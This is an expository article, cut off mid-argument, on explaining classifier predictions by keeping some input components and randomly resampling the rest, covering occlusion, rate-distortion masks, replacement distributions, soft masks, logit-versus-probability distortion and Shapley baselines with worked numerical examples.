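# Feature Attribution by Fixing Part of an Input and Resampling the Rest

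## Explaining a prediction by hiding part of the input

Feature attribution means finding which parts of an input a machine-learning model's output depended on. Many methods do this by keeping some parts of the input, replacing the rest, running the model again, and measuring how much the output changes. If the replacement values are drawn at random from a chosen distribution, the altered input is a random vector, which *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen et al., 2019) calls an "obfuscation" of the original. Other researchers call much the same operation occlusion, perturbation, ablation or marginalisation.

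An input is a list of numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. Each number is a component, such as the brightness of one pixel or one entry in a patient's record. A classifier is a function $\Phi$ that takes an input and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the input is to belong to some class. The function may contain millions of weights, but attribution by experiment relies on the values of $\Phi$ at different inputs.

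A classifier's high accuracy doesn't show which parts of the input it uses. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) describes a hypothetical dataset in which polar bears are the only animals photographed in snow. A classifier could identify every polar bear correctly by detecting snow and ignoring the bear. Hiding the bear and leaving the snow would reveal this, because the classifier's score for "polar bear" would stay high.

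An explanation can be a number for each component, which is how *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines the task. It can also be a subset of the components. The kept subset $S$ contains those that stay at their original values, and the hidden complement $\bar S$ contains the rest. Both forms require a decision about what "hidden" means, and that decision matters a great deal. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions of this sort. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical rankings would give 1).

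### Why absence has to be simulated

A trained network needs a value for every input component, so we can't do the cleanest experiment, which would be to run the classifier without the hidden ones. For example, a network for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels expects 150,528 numbers, and no number means "nothing here". Filling the gaps with black pixels, or with zero for a missing income, still gives the network a real colour or a real income.

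Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko listed three ways around this in 2008, as described in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017). You can label the component as unknown, but few classifiers permit that. You can retrain the model without the component, but this is infeasible for a deep network with thousands of inputs, and it tells you about a different model from the one you wanted to explain. Or you can simulate the component's absence by averaging the prediction over values it might have had. Only this last method works for large neural networks in general.

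Simulating missing input has a drawback, because whatever fills the gap is also evidence. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a green patch, which removes what was underneath but may also look like grass, and so raise the score of animals that often appear on grass. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When irrelevant parts of the scan were blacked out, the prediction flipped to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. The blacked-out scan is an off-distribution input, unlike anything in the training data. So when a score falls after part of an input is hidden, the cause may be the lost information or the unfamiliar input that results, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

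### From grey squares to random values

The best-known early version is the occlusion test in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). To find out whether an image classifier was locating the object or using its surroundings, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The resulting map shows where covering the image lowers that probability. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top prediction became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in one of the network's upper layers responded to the text on the bodywork, but the classification was most sensitive to the wheel.

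Grey here is a baseline, a single fixed replacement value. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) instead used small patches of random pixels, 11 by 11, at about 5,000 positions per image. They had a slightly different aim, which was to find the region of the image that each unit inside the network responds to, so they measured the change in single units. The same paper also includes an early search for a subset of the image to keep. The researchers started from a correctly classified scene, repeatedly removed the segment whose removal lowered the score least, and stopped when the classification failed. For bedrooms, the simplified picture still contained the bed in 87% of cases and a window in 21%.

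A sliding square tests one region of one shape at a time. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, made the region itself the unknown. A mask is a vector of zeros and ones that encodes which components stay; they used a soft mask $m$, which also allows values in between, so that a pixel can be partly replaced by an average colour, by noise or by a blurred copy of the image. They then looked for the mask that minimises

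$$\lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c(\text{masked image}),$$

where $f_c$ is the score of the class in question. The first term charges for every bit of image that the mask deletes, at a price $\lambda$, and the second rewards a low score. Gradient descent, which adjusts the mask a little at a time in the direction that lowers the total, needed about 300 steps.

Optimising a mask can produce unwanted results. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's pictures, the mask left the object, a pole, intact and drew sharp, unnatural marks in the sky, which lowered the score just as well. They responded by penalising ragged masks, computing masks at low resolution and jittering them at random. Dabkowski and Gal, who trained a second network to produce masks in one pass, chose the filling afresh each time, using a blurred copy of the image half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise. A mask that exploits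 the quirks of one filling does badly when the filling keeps changing, which is a practical reason for random replacement that doesn't depend on any theory of what absence means.

Macdonald and colleagues made the randomness part of the definition, calling a subset relevant if the expected score stays nearly constant when everything outside it varies at random. They added a name and a precise optimisation problem, but random filling was by then at least five years old, and averaging over possible values was older still.

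### Three ways to draw the hidden values

"At random" leaves open from which distribution, which is the replacement distribution. A table with two columns is enough to show the main options.

| Age group | Drives |
|---|---|
| child | no |
| child | no |
| adult | no |
| adult | yes |
| adult | yes |

To explain the prediction for the first row, we keep the age group and hide the driving column. Marginal replacement draws from the whole driving column, $p(X_2)$, regardless of the kept value. Two in five draws are "yes", and each of these produces a child who drives, a combination that doesn't appear in the table. Conditional replacement draws from $p(X_2 \mid X_1 = \text{child})$, using only rows with the kept value. Neither child in the table drives, so every draw is "no".

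Now suppose the model returns 1 for drivers and 0 for everyone else. Its output for the first row is 0. With the age group kept, the average output is 0.4 under marginal replacement and 0 under conditional replacement. So under conditional replacement, unlike marginal replacement, age alone is enough to preserve the prediction, even though the model does not use age. Whether this counts for or against conditional replacement is disputed. According to *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026), the answer depends on whether the explanation should be true to the model or to the data.

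The third option, the product of marginals $p(X_1)\,p(X_2)$, differs from marginal replacement only when at least two components are hidden. When both columns are hidden, marginal replacement draws them together as a whole row, so it never produces a child who drives. The product of marginals draws each column separately and produces such a child with probability 2/5 × 2/5, or 16%.

For any number of components the distributions are:

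- **marginal:** $p(X_{\bar S})$, which preserves the dependence among the hidden components and breaks their link to the kept ones
- **conditional:** $p(X_{\bar S} \mid X_S = x_S)$, which preserves both
- **product of marginals:** $\prod_{i \in \bar S} p(X_i)$, which breaks both

If all components are independent of one another, the three are identical. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) recovers established attribution methods from each of the three by changing only the measure used to average the model's output.

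The differences are easy to see in images. For marginal replacement, Zintgraf and colleagues took a patch from the same place in another photograph, which leaves a visible seam. Drawing every pixel separately would give something like television static. For conditional replacement, they fitted a normal distribution to small patches and sampled the hidden pixels given only the surrounding pixels, as an approximation to conditioning on the whole visible image. The conditional maps concentrated more closely on the object, because a patch now scores highly only if it matters for the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours. A stretch of uniform background scores low because the sampler puts back nearly what was there. Each image took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the network, with only ten samples per patch.

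### Is it enough to keep, or does it hurt to lose?

One can ask whether keeping a subset of the input preserves the output, or whether hiding it destroys the output. Fong and Vedaldi called the corresponding searches the "preservation game" and the "deletion game", and Dabkowski and Gal wrote of the smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region.

The smallest subset that preserves a score when everything else is hidden can differ in size from the smallest subset that destroys the score when hidden. Suppose a score is 1 if either of two components is present and 0 otherwise, and both are present. Keeping one of them preserves the score, but you must hide both to destroy it. If the score instead requires both components, you must keep both to preserve it, and hiding either one destroys it. Redundant evidence therefore makes the preserving subset small and the destroying subset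 large, while evidence that only works in combination has the opposite effect.

In practice, either the sufficient region or the destroying region can be smaller. In Dabkowski and Gal's photograph of seals, the smallest sufficient region shows a single seal, mostly parts of a face with whiskers, and the classifier's confidence in "seal" is still above 90%. The smallest destroying region is much larger because it has to remove the evidence for seals from the whole picture. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that deletion generally took fewer pixels than preservation. A heatmap is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether deletion or preservation produced it.

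*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines sufficiency and necessity exactly. Let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the features in $S$ are kept and the rest are random, so $v(\emptyset)$ is the average when nothing is kept. A function like $v$, which gives every subset a number, is called a value function. The subset $S$ is $\epsilon$-sufficient if $v(S)$ is within $\epsilon$ of the original output $\Phi(x)$. It is $\epsilon$-necessary if $v(\bar S)$ is within $\epsilon$ of $v(\emptyset)$, which means that hiding $S$ has about the same effect on the average output as hiding everything.

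The two kinds of subset can differ, but under a mild condition they must overlap. Suppose that $A$ is sufficient and remains so whichever components you add to it, that $B$ is necessary, and that they have no component in common. Then hiding $B$ leaves all of $A$ visible, so the output must lie within $\epsilon$ of $\Phi(x)$. But $B$ is necessary, so the same output must lie within $\epsilon$ of $v(\emptyset)$. Both can hold only if $\Phi(x)$ and $v(\emptyset)$ are within $2\epsilon$ of each other, so $A$ and $B$ must overlap whenever the original prediction differs from the average by more than that. The argument needs $A$ to remain sufficient as components are added, which can fail in a neural network because adding a true component can lower a score.

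### The choices that specify a method

The explanations so far are local, meaning that each concerns one prediction for one input. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The classic example is the permutation test, which shuffles one column across all the rows and measures how much worse the model's predictions get. Shuffling is marginal replacement of a single component, so the hiding operation is the same and only the quantity measured is different. Local and global explanations can disagree. For example, a rare blood marker might decide one patient's diagnosis but barely affect the average over thousands of patients.

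*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) turned this observation into a framework. In this framework, three choices define any method that explains a model by removing components: how the method removes the components, what model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises the results. The paper fits 26 existing methods into the framework. The table shows a few of them, including KernelSHAP, a widely used method that scores each component by its Shapley value, which is roughly its average contribution over all the orders in which components could be added.

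| Method | Removal | Behaviour measured | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (Zeiler and Fergus) | zeros | prediction | hide one region at a time |
| Minimal images (Zhou and colleagues) | extend neighbouring pixels | prediction | subset that keeps the score high |
| Prediction difference analysis (Zintgraf and colleagues) | conditional | prediction | hide one region at a time |
| Meaningful perturbation (Fong and Vedaldi) | blur | prediction | subset whose loss makes the score low |
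| KernelSHAP | marginal | prediction | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | marginal | loss over the dataset | hide one component at a time |

The choices are independent, so changing any one of them gives a new method. Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new combinations this way. Some changes affect the meaning of the result more than you might expect. For example, a component that pushes the model confidently towards a wrong answer counts as strong support if you measure the predicted score, but as harmful if you measure the loss, which compares the output with the true label.

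The framework also gives a test of whether a method fully hides part of an input. If the kept values stay the same, changing the hidden values should not change the output. Replacing the hidden values with zeros passes this test, as does averaging over their marginal or conditional distribution. Blurring fails because the blurred region is computed from the pixels it is meant to hide, and a large smooth shape such as a mountain remains largely visible.

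Macdonald and colleagues' method also fits this framework, though it is not among the 26. It removes components by replacing them with draws from a chosen distribution, measures the squared change in the score, and reports the smallest subset of components that, when held fixed, keeps the average change below a limit.

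## How an obfuscated input is built and scored

Building an obfuscated input takes an original input $x$, a kept subset $S$, and a replacement distribution $\mathcal V$ over whole inputs. Macdonald and colleagues draw a complete random vector $n$ from $\mathcal V$, then overwrite it with the original values at the positions in $S$. The result is a random vector $y$ with

$$y_S = x_S, \qquad y_{\bar S} = n_{\bar S}.$$

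For example, suppose a lender's classifier takes three yes-or-no answers. It approves applicants who have a salary or savings, and who also have a clean credit record. In symbols, $\Phi(x) = (x_1 \text{ or } x_2) \text{ and } x_3$, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. An applicant with $x = (1,1,1)$ gets a loan, so $\Phi(x) = 1$. Suppose the answers under $\mathcal V$ are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If we keep only the credit record, $y$ is equally likely to be $(0,0,1)$, $(0,1,1)$, $(1,0,1)$ or $(1,1,1)$. The classifier approves all but the first, so the output stays the same with probability 3/4.

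As in marginal replacement, the draw of $n$ does not depend on the kept values, so hidden components stay correlated with one another but not with the kept ones. Suppose we change $\mathcal V$ so that the first and third answers always agree, so everyone with a salary has a clean record and nobody else does. If we keep the salary, the credit record is still a coin toss, and the probability of approval is 1/2. Under conditional replacement, the record would always be clean, and the probability would be 1. When the answers are independent coin tosses, the two procedures give the same result.

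### Expected distortion

Macdonald and colleagues score a kept subset by its expected distortion, which is half the average squared change in the output:

$$D(S) = \mathbb E\left[\tfrac12\big(\Phi(x) - \Phi(y)\big)^2\right].$$

The factor of ½ in the distortion is a convention. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021) leave it out in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, which doubles every distortion but doesn't change which subset has the lowest.

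Expected distortion is the sum of a squared bias and a variance, each halved:

$$D(S) = \tfrac12\big(\Phi(x) - \mathbb E[\Phi(y)]\big)^2 + \tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}[\Phi(y)].$$

The bias term is large if the average output is far from the original, and the variance term is large if the output varies a lot between draws. Low distortion therefore requires more than an average output close to the original. Suppose a classifier gives $x$ a score of 0.5, and after obfuscation the score is 0 half of the time and 1 the other half. The average is still 0.5, so if a value function uses only the mean, its value does not change, but the distortion is 1/8, all of it from the variance term.

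Here are the numbers for the lender, with $x = (1,1,1)$ and fair coins:

| Kept subset | Probability that the output stays the same | Half squared bias | Half variance | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3/8 | 25/128 | 15/128 | 5/16 |
| {1} or {2} | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| {3} | 3/4 | 1/32 | 3/32 | 1/8 |
| {1, 2} | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| {1, 3} or {2, 3} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

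The credit record is the best single component to keep. Keeping both salary and savings is no better than keeping either one alone.

A fixed baseline would lose some of this detail. If we replace every hidden answer with 0, each subset has only one possible $y$, so the variance is always zero. Keeping only the credit record then gives $(0,0,1)$, which the lender rejects, and the distortion is 1/2, the same as if we had kept nothing. Random replacement gives the credit record some importance because it also tries cases in which the applicant has a salary or savings.

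With three bits we can list every case, but with a real network we usually have to sample. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021), Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues averaged over 64 noise draws in their image experiments. That gives a fairly rough estimate. For the lender's subset {3}, which has a true distortion of 0.125, 64 draws would give a standard error of about 0.03.

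### How few components are enough?

Keeping everything always gives zero distortion, so the score is only informative alongside the size of the subset. The rate-distortion function gives the smallest size that meets a distortion limit $\epsilon$:

$$R(\epsilon) = \min\{\,|S| : D(S) \le \epsilon\,\}.$$

Macdonald and colleagues borrowed the name from the theory of lossy compression, which studies how short a description can be if we tolerate some error. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has an image that a network classifies as a monkey, and can send Bob only a limited number of pixels. Bob fills in the rest at random and runs the same network. Alice's best choice is the set of pixels that mattered most for the answer "monkey". The analogy with compression is loose because $R$ counts components, not bits. It counts a pixel that Bob could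 have guessed the same as a surprising one, and it doesn't count the information Bob needs to know where each pixel belongs.

For the lender, the table gives

$$R(\epsilon) = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if } 0 \le \epsilon < 1/8,\\ 1 & \text{if } 1/8 \le \epsilon < 5/16,\\ 0 & \text{if } \epsilon \ge 5/16. \end{cases}$$

When the distortion limit is below 1/8, we need to keep the credit record plus either salary or savings, so two subsets tie for smallest. From 1/8 the credit record is enough on its own, and from 5/16 we don't need to keep anything. Kolek and colleagues instead fix the subset's size and minimise the distortion. For sizes 0, 1 and 2, the lowest distortions are 5/16, 1/8 and 0, which is the same trade-off between size and distortion.

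For yes-or-no functions, a distortion limit is also a limit on a probability. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call $S$ a $\delta$-relevant set if the output stays the same with probability at least $\delta$ when the other bits are uniformly random. The squared change is 1 if the output flips and 0 if it doesn't, so

$$D(S) = \tfrac12 P\big(\Phi(y) \ne \Phi(x)\big) = \tfrac12\Big(1 - P\big(\Phi(y) = \Phi(x)\big)\Big).$$

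So $S$ is $\delta$-relevant exactly when $D(S) \le (1-\delta)/2$. For instance, the credit record alone is 3/4-relevant, and its distortion is $(1 - 3/4)/2 = 1/8$.

Wäldchen and colleagues condition the probability on $y_S = x_S$, which makes no difference for independent uniform bits. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) uses the same conditional formula for arbitrary distributions and calls the result a "local δ-sufficient reason". When components are dependent, this definition differs from the one based on obfuscation. In the population where salary and credit record always agree, the salary alone is sufficient with probability 1 by the conditional formula, but only 1/2-relevant if we build $y$ by obfuscation. The two definitions look almost identical, so it's worth checking which one a paper uses.

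$\delta$-relevance is also closely linked to Shapley values. Let $\nu(S)$ be the mean output with $S$ kept, minus the mean output when every component is random. Wäldchen and colleagues show that $S$ is $\delta$-relevant exactly when $|\nu(S) + \mathbb E[\Phi] - \Phi(x)| \le 1 - \delta$. The mean is enough because it determines the variance of a yes-or-no output. But Shapley values divide a total among individual components, whereas the goal of searching for a $\delta$-relevant set is to find a small group that reaches a target together.

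Relevance in this sense depends on how often the classifier gives the same output for random inputs. At $\delta = 3/8$, the empty set is a valid explanation of the lender's decision, since the lender approves 3/8 of random applicants. This could be a problem when a classifier gives the same output for most inputs. If a spam filter accepts 97% of random messages, the smallest explanation for accepting any message at $\delta = 0.95$ is the empty set.

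Adding a component can also increase the distortion. Suppose the lender also approves an applicant with savings and a clean record but no salary, $x = (0,1,1)$. Keeping the record preserves the approval with probability 3/4. Also keeping the missing salary lowers this probability to 1/2, because the decision then depends entirely on the savings. So a subset that meets a limit of $\delta = 0.7$ can fail it when we keep another of the applicant's values. Bassan and colleagues identify this lack of monotonicity as a general property of local explanations, and it is part of why small subsets are hard to find.

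### Soft masks

The number of subsets doubles with every extra component, so Macdonald and colleagues let the mask take values between zero and one. The soft version of the obfuscated input is

$$y = x \odot s + n \odot (1 - s), \qquad s \in [0,1]^d,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies vectors component by component. An entry of 1 keeps a component, an entry of 0 hides it, and anything in between mixes the original value with the random one. The sum of the entries, $\lVert s \rVert_1$, takes the place of the subset's size, and a penalty $\lambda \lVert s \rVert_1$ added to the distortion takes the place of the limit $\epsilon$.

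The mean and covariance of the soft version are

$$\mathbb E[y] = x \odot s + \mathbb E[n] \odot (1-s), \qquad \operatorname{Cov}[y] = \operatorname{diag}(1-s)\,\operatorname{Cov}[n]\,\operatorname{diag}(1-s).$$

As $s_i$ rises from 0 to 1, the mean of component $i$ moves linearly from the replacement mean to the original value, and its standard deviation shrinks by the factor $1 - s_i$. The correlation between two partly hidden components doesn't change.

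However, a partly kept component may still be fully revealed. Suppose a component is a bit and its mask entry is 0.3. The mixture is either 0.3 or 1 if the original bit is 1, and either 0 or 0.7 if the original bit is 0. These cases share no values, so anyone who knows the mask can recover the original bit from every draw, even though the penalty is only 0.3 times that for keeping the whole component. The same holds for every mask value above 0 except 1/2. With a fixed baseline, it holds for 1/2 too, because we can subtract the baseline's share and rescale what remains.

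A weakened signal can remain readable, though this doesn't show that a network uses such traces. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) reports an analogous result for features inside a network. Training had weakened a feature in the hidden layer until linear probes, simple classifiers trained to detect it, did little better than chance. A more flexible probe built from decision trees still detected the feature with an AUROC of about 0.72 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), down from 0.93 before the weakening. Adding Gaussian noise at 10% of the layer's original signal strength lowered the AUROC to about 0.50. So scaling the feature down had left a lot of information in place, but a little noise made that information unreadable to this probe.

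With Gaussian replacement, information about the original value leaks through gradually as $s_i$ rises. If the original value and the noise are both normally distributed with the same variance, the mixture carries $\tfrac12 \log_2\!\big(1 + s_i^2/(1-s_i)^2\big)$ bits about the original. That is about 0.009 bits at $s_i = 0.1$, 0.5 bits at $s_i = 0.5$ and 3.2 bits at $s_i = 0.9$, while the penalty rises only in proportion to $s_i$. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) mixes features inside the network with noise by the same formula, but penalises an upper estimate of the number of bits that get through. In a photograph of monkeys, the faces receive up to 3 bits per pixel and the tree close to zero. If a region scores zero, the network can do without it, although it may still use that region when there is no noise.

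Another problem with soft masks is that the best one may not correspond to any subset. We can extend the lender's rule to fractions as $\min(\max(x_1, x_2), x_3)$, which gives the same answers as before on zeros and ones. For the applicant $(1,1,1)$, if we keep the credit record, hide the savings and give the salary a mask value of $t$, the distortion is $(1-t)^2/8$. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 1/8$, the distortion plus penalty is 0.25 if we either hide or keep the salary completely, but only about 0.22 at $t = 1/2$.

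Many masks end up with values close to zero or one even when nothing forces them to. Heiß, Levie and colleagues (2020), in *In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities*, note that their penalty allows intermediate values but that they don't see them in their experiments. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which optimises a soft mask to preserve a network's internal representation of an image, also reports nearly binary results. A more direct approach is to make the mask random. Kolek and colleagues describe a version in which each entry is either zero or one, with an adjustable probability, so the distortion is measured on binary masks. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) uses a variant of the Hard Concrete distribution, a continuous distribution with extra probability at exactly 0 and exactly 1. The variant has extra probability only at 0, so it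 can hide a component completely but can only come close to keeping one completely.

### Hiding something other than pixels

A single pixel rarely means much by itself. Kolek and colleagues therefore write the input as $x = f(h)$, where $h = (h_1, \dots, h_k)$ is some other description of the same signal and $f$ turns that description back into an input. They apply the mask to the description:

$$y = f\big(s \odot h + (1-s) \odot v\big), \qquad v \sim \mathcal V_s.$$

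If $f$ leaves its argument unchanged and $\mathcal V_s$ is the same for every mask, this is the 2019 definition. But $h$ can also consist of the frequencies in a sound, or the internal code of a generative model. Each $h_i$ may be a vector. For a recording of an instrument, we could set $k = 2$, with one component for the entire magnitude spectrum (how strong each frequency is) and one for the phase spectrum (how the waves line up). The mask then shows which of the two the classifier needs.

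How an image is described determines what counts as a small explanation. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) uses wavelet coefficients, which describe an image as a sum of coarse and fine patterns. A few coarse coefficients cover a large smooth area such as a blurry sky, while the sharp edges in fur take many fine ones. In a photograph of a snail, Kolek and colleagues found that the pixel mask kept the inner shell and part of the head, whereas the wavelet mask kept the shell without the head. Both can be right, because the size of the same part of the picture depends on whether it is measured in pixels or wavelet coefficients.

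Soft masks need extra care with some descriptions of the input, such as phases. Phases are angles, so 0.1 and 6.2 radians are nearly the same phase, but their average is about 3.1, which is nearly opposite. A half-kept phase can therefore be further from the original than the random replacement is. For audio, Kolek and colleagues used random masks with values close to zero or one, which largely avoids this problem.

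The other change is the subscript in $\mathcal V_s$, which lets the replacement distribution depend on the mask. Heiß and colleagues had already swapped the noise used in 2019 for an inpainter that receives the kept part of the input, to approximate conditional replacement. The 2021 definition covers both the noise and the inpainter.

It is also broad enough to allow replacements that depend on the values they should hide. One example is a blurred copy of the image. A much milder example is the noise in Kolek and colleagues' pixel experiments, which has the mean and standard deviation of the original image's pixels, so changing a hidden pixel slightly changes the noise. Covert and colleagues find the same flaw in the tabular version of LIME, a popular method that fits a simple additive model to perturbed inputs. When LIME hides a category, it draws a replacement only from the other categories.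 It therefore always flips a yes-or-no answer, which reveals the original. The 2019 definition doesn't have this problem as long as we choose $\mathcal V$ without looking at $x$.

### Before or after the softmax?

Kolek and colleagues also leave open how to measure the change in the output. For a model that predicts several numbers, they use the squared distance between the two output vectors, or between selected entries. For a classifier, the main choice is between raw scores and probabilities. Most classifiers compute a raw score $z_c$, called a logit, for each class and convert the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_i e^{z_i}$.

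The table compares the options for two classes with original logits (10, 0), which give the first class a probability of 0.99995. It shows half the squared change for three possible results of obfuscation. The last column uses the log-odds of the first class, $\log(p_1/(1-p_1))$, which Covert and colleagues mention as another option.

| Logits after obfuscation | Change in first logit | Change in probability | Change in log-odds |
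|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 12.5 | 0.00002 | 12.5 |
| (10, 12) | 0 | 0.39 | 72 |
| (15, 5) | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |

With (10, 12), the prediction changes to the second class, but the distortion in the first logit is zero because only the second logit changed. With (15, 5), the distortion in the first logit is large, even though both logits rose by the same amount and the probabilities are therefore unchanged.

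Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, exploited this second effect. They altered VGG19, a standard image classifier, by adding to every logit the same quantity, ten times the summed activations at the top left corner of the last pooling layer. The altered network gives exactly the same probabilities as the original for every image. But when they applied Grad-CAM, a heatmap method that uses gradients, to the logits, the heatmaps moved to the top left corner whatever the picture showed, while heatmaps for the probabilities didn't change. Their experiment concerns gradients, but a logit-based distortion has the same weakness, because randomising that corner would move every logit in the altered network. The problem can also arise without an attacker. Lerma and Lucas argue in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods,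 What is Best?* (2023) that separate training runs may produce equivalent models whose pre-softmax scores behave very differently.

The argument for using logits is that probabilities saturate. With (5, 0), the first class has lost half of its lead, but its probability has hardly changed. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) attributes logits partly because the gradient of the softmax vanishes for very confident predictions. A search that follows the gradient then gets little guidance from it. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which tests explanations on models with planted triggers, several gradient-based methods located the trigger more accurately when they explained logits rather than probabilities, although the gap narrowed as the number of classes grew.

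Papers in this line of work differ in whether they use probabilities or logits. Macdonald and colleagues define $\Phi$ as a score between 0 and 1 but computed their relevance maps on logits. Kolek and colleagues used probabilities for images and logits for audio. Logits have no common scale, so the same penalty $\lambda$ can be mild for one input and severe for another. In Heiß and colleagues' instrument classifier, the mallet scored only 0.005 for magnitude and 0.217 for phase, while most instruments scored close to 1 on at least one of the two. The mallet scored low because replacing the whole signal changed its logit very little compared with the penalty. Heiß and colleagues concluded that $\lambda$ generally needs adjusting for each case.

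Log-odds look like the best compromise in the table because they reflect the lost lead and the flipped prediction but are unaffected by the common shift. However, they have no upper limit, so a few extreme draws can dominate the average. A single draw that takes the log-odds from 10 to −10 contributes 200, as much as sixteen draws like the one in the first row.

When the model's output is a probability, a limit on distortion also limits how often the predicted class can change. Suppose the original probability is 0.9 and the expected distortion is 0.01. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the probability falls to 0.5 or below is at most $2 \times 0.01 / 0.4^2$, or 12.5%, so the kept subset preserves the predicted class at least 87.5% of the time. A single logit gives no such bound, because the predicted class can change even when the distortion is zero.

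## Which distribution should fill the hidden components

In the lender example, marginal and conditional replacement gave the same scores because the hidden answers were independent coin tosses. In most real data, components depend on one another. Age is correlated with income, for example, and income with postcode. The average output with a subset kept then depends on how we draw the remaining components. Sarpong and Commey call the choice of how to draw them often the most consequential modelling choice in attribution based on Shapley values, which give each component its average contribution over all orders of adding components.

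### One kept value, six answers

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga et al., 2025) uses the example of predicting an employee's salary from age, education and seniority. To add numbers to this example, suppose half of the employees are over 40. Three quarters of these have a degree, compared with one quarter of the rest. An employee is senior exactly when they are over 40 and have a degree. The model does not use the degree. It outputs 1, for a high salary, if an employee is both senior and over 40, and 0 otherwise.

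Suppose we keep the fact that an employee has a degree and hide the other two columns. The average output depends on the replacement distribution:

| Replacement | Source of the hidden values | What would the model output, on average... | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed baseline | one point $r_{\bar S}$, here "40 or under, not senior" | if everything else were at the baseline? | 0 |
| independent noise | $\prod_{i \in \bar S} q_i$, here fair coins | if everything else were arbitrary? | 1/4 |
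| product of marginals | $\prod_{i \in \bar S} p(X_i)$ | if each other value came from a different random employee? | 3/16 |
| marginal | $p(X_{\bar S})$ | if the other values all came from one random employee? | 3/8 |
| conditional | $p(X_{\bar S} \mid X_S = x_S)$ | for a random employee who has a degree? | 3/4 |
| causal graph | $p(X_{\bar S} \mid \mathrm{do}(X_S = x_S))$ | if we gave a random employee a degree? | 1/2 |

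The "do" in the last row means we set the value from outside instead of observing it. Giving every employee a degree would make those over 40 senior, but it wouldn't change anyone's age, so half of the employees would be over 40 and senior. Conditional replacement gives 3/4 because three quarters of the employees who already have degrees are over 40.

Hiding the degree as well wouldn't change the answer with the first four replacements, because the model doesn't use it, but the degree appears to matter with the last two.

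The first four distributions also differ in how many impossible employees they create. With fair coins, 1/4 of the draws are senior and under 40, a combination nobody in the company has. With the product of marginals, 3/16 of the draws are. Marginal replacement never produces this combination, but in 1/8 of the draws it still combines the kept degree with someone who is over 40 and not senior.

A fixed baseline needs only one model call per subset, but the credits depend on the baseline chosen. Sarpong and Commey take the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and the input (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), each component gets a credit of 1/2. With baseline (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the Shapley values from marginal replacement are the mean of the single-baseline Shapley values computed with each row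 of a reference dataset as the baseline. If half the rows were (0, 0) and half were (1, 0), the credits in this example would be 1/4 and 3/4.

Covert and colleagues point out that using each column's average as a single baseline matches marginal replacement only if the model is linear, and matches conditional replacement only if the model is linear and the components are independent.

Averaging over data also makes the credit depend on how common each value is. Suppose a model adds two independent columns that contain only 1s and 2s. The value 2 makes up 90% of the first column and 10% of the second. For the input (2, 2), the credits are 0.1 and 0.9, although the model treats the columns identically. Sundararajan and Najmi, who devised this kind of example, saw it as a failure of symmetry. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum reply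 that the result makes sense because the value further from its average does more to explain why the output is unusual.

### The case for marginal replacement

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, in 2017. They defined hiding as conditional replacement, but conditional distributions are hard to compute, so they approximated them with the marginal distribution. This approximation is exact if the components are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with the marginal distribution in the first place. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional distribution.

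Their argument separates a person's real attributes from the values that someone enters into the program. In the world, a person's salary may depend on their age. But if you change the salary field on a form, the age field stays as it was. The program computes its output from the fields alone, so the fields cause the output, whatever causes what outside the computer. Keeping $S$ then means setting those fields to $x_S$, which is an intervention:

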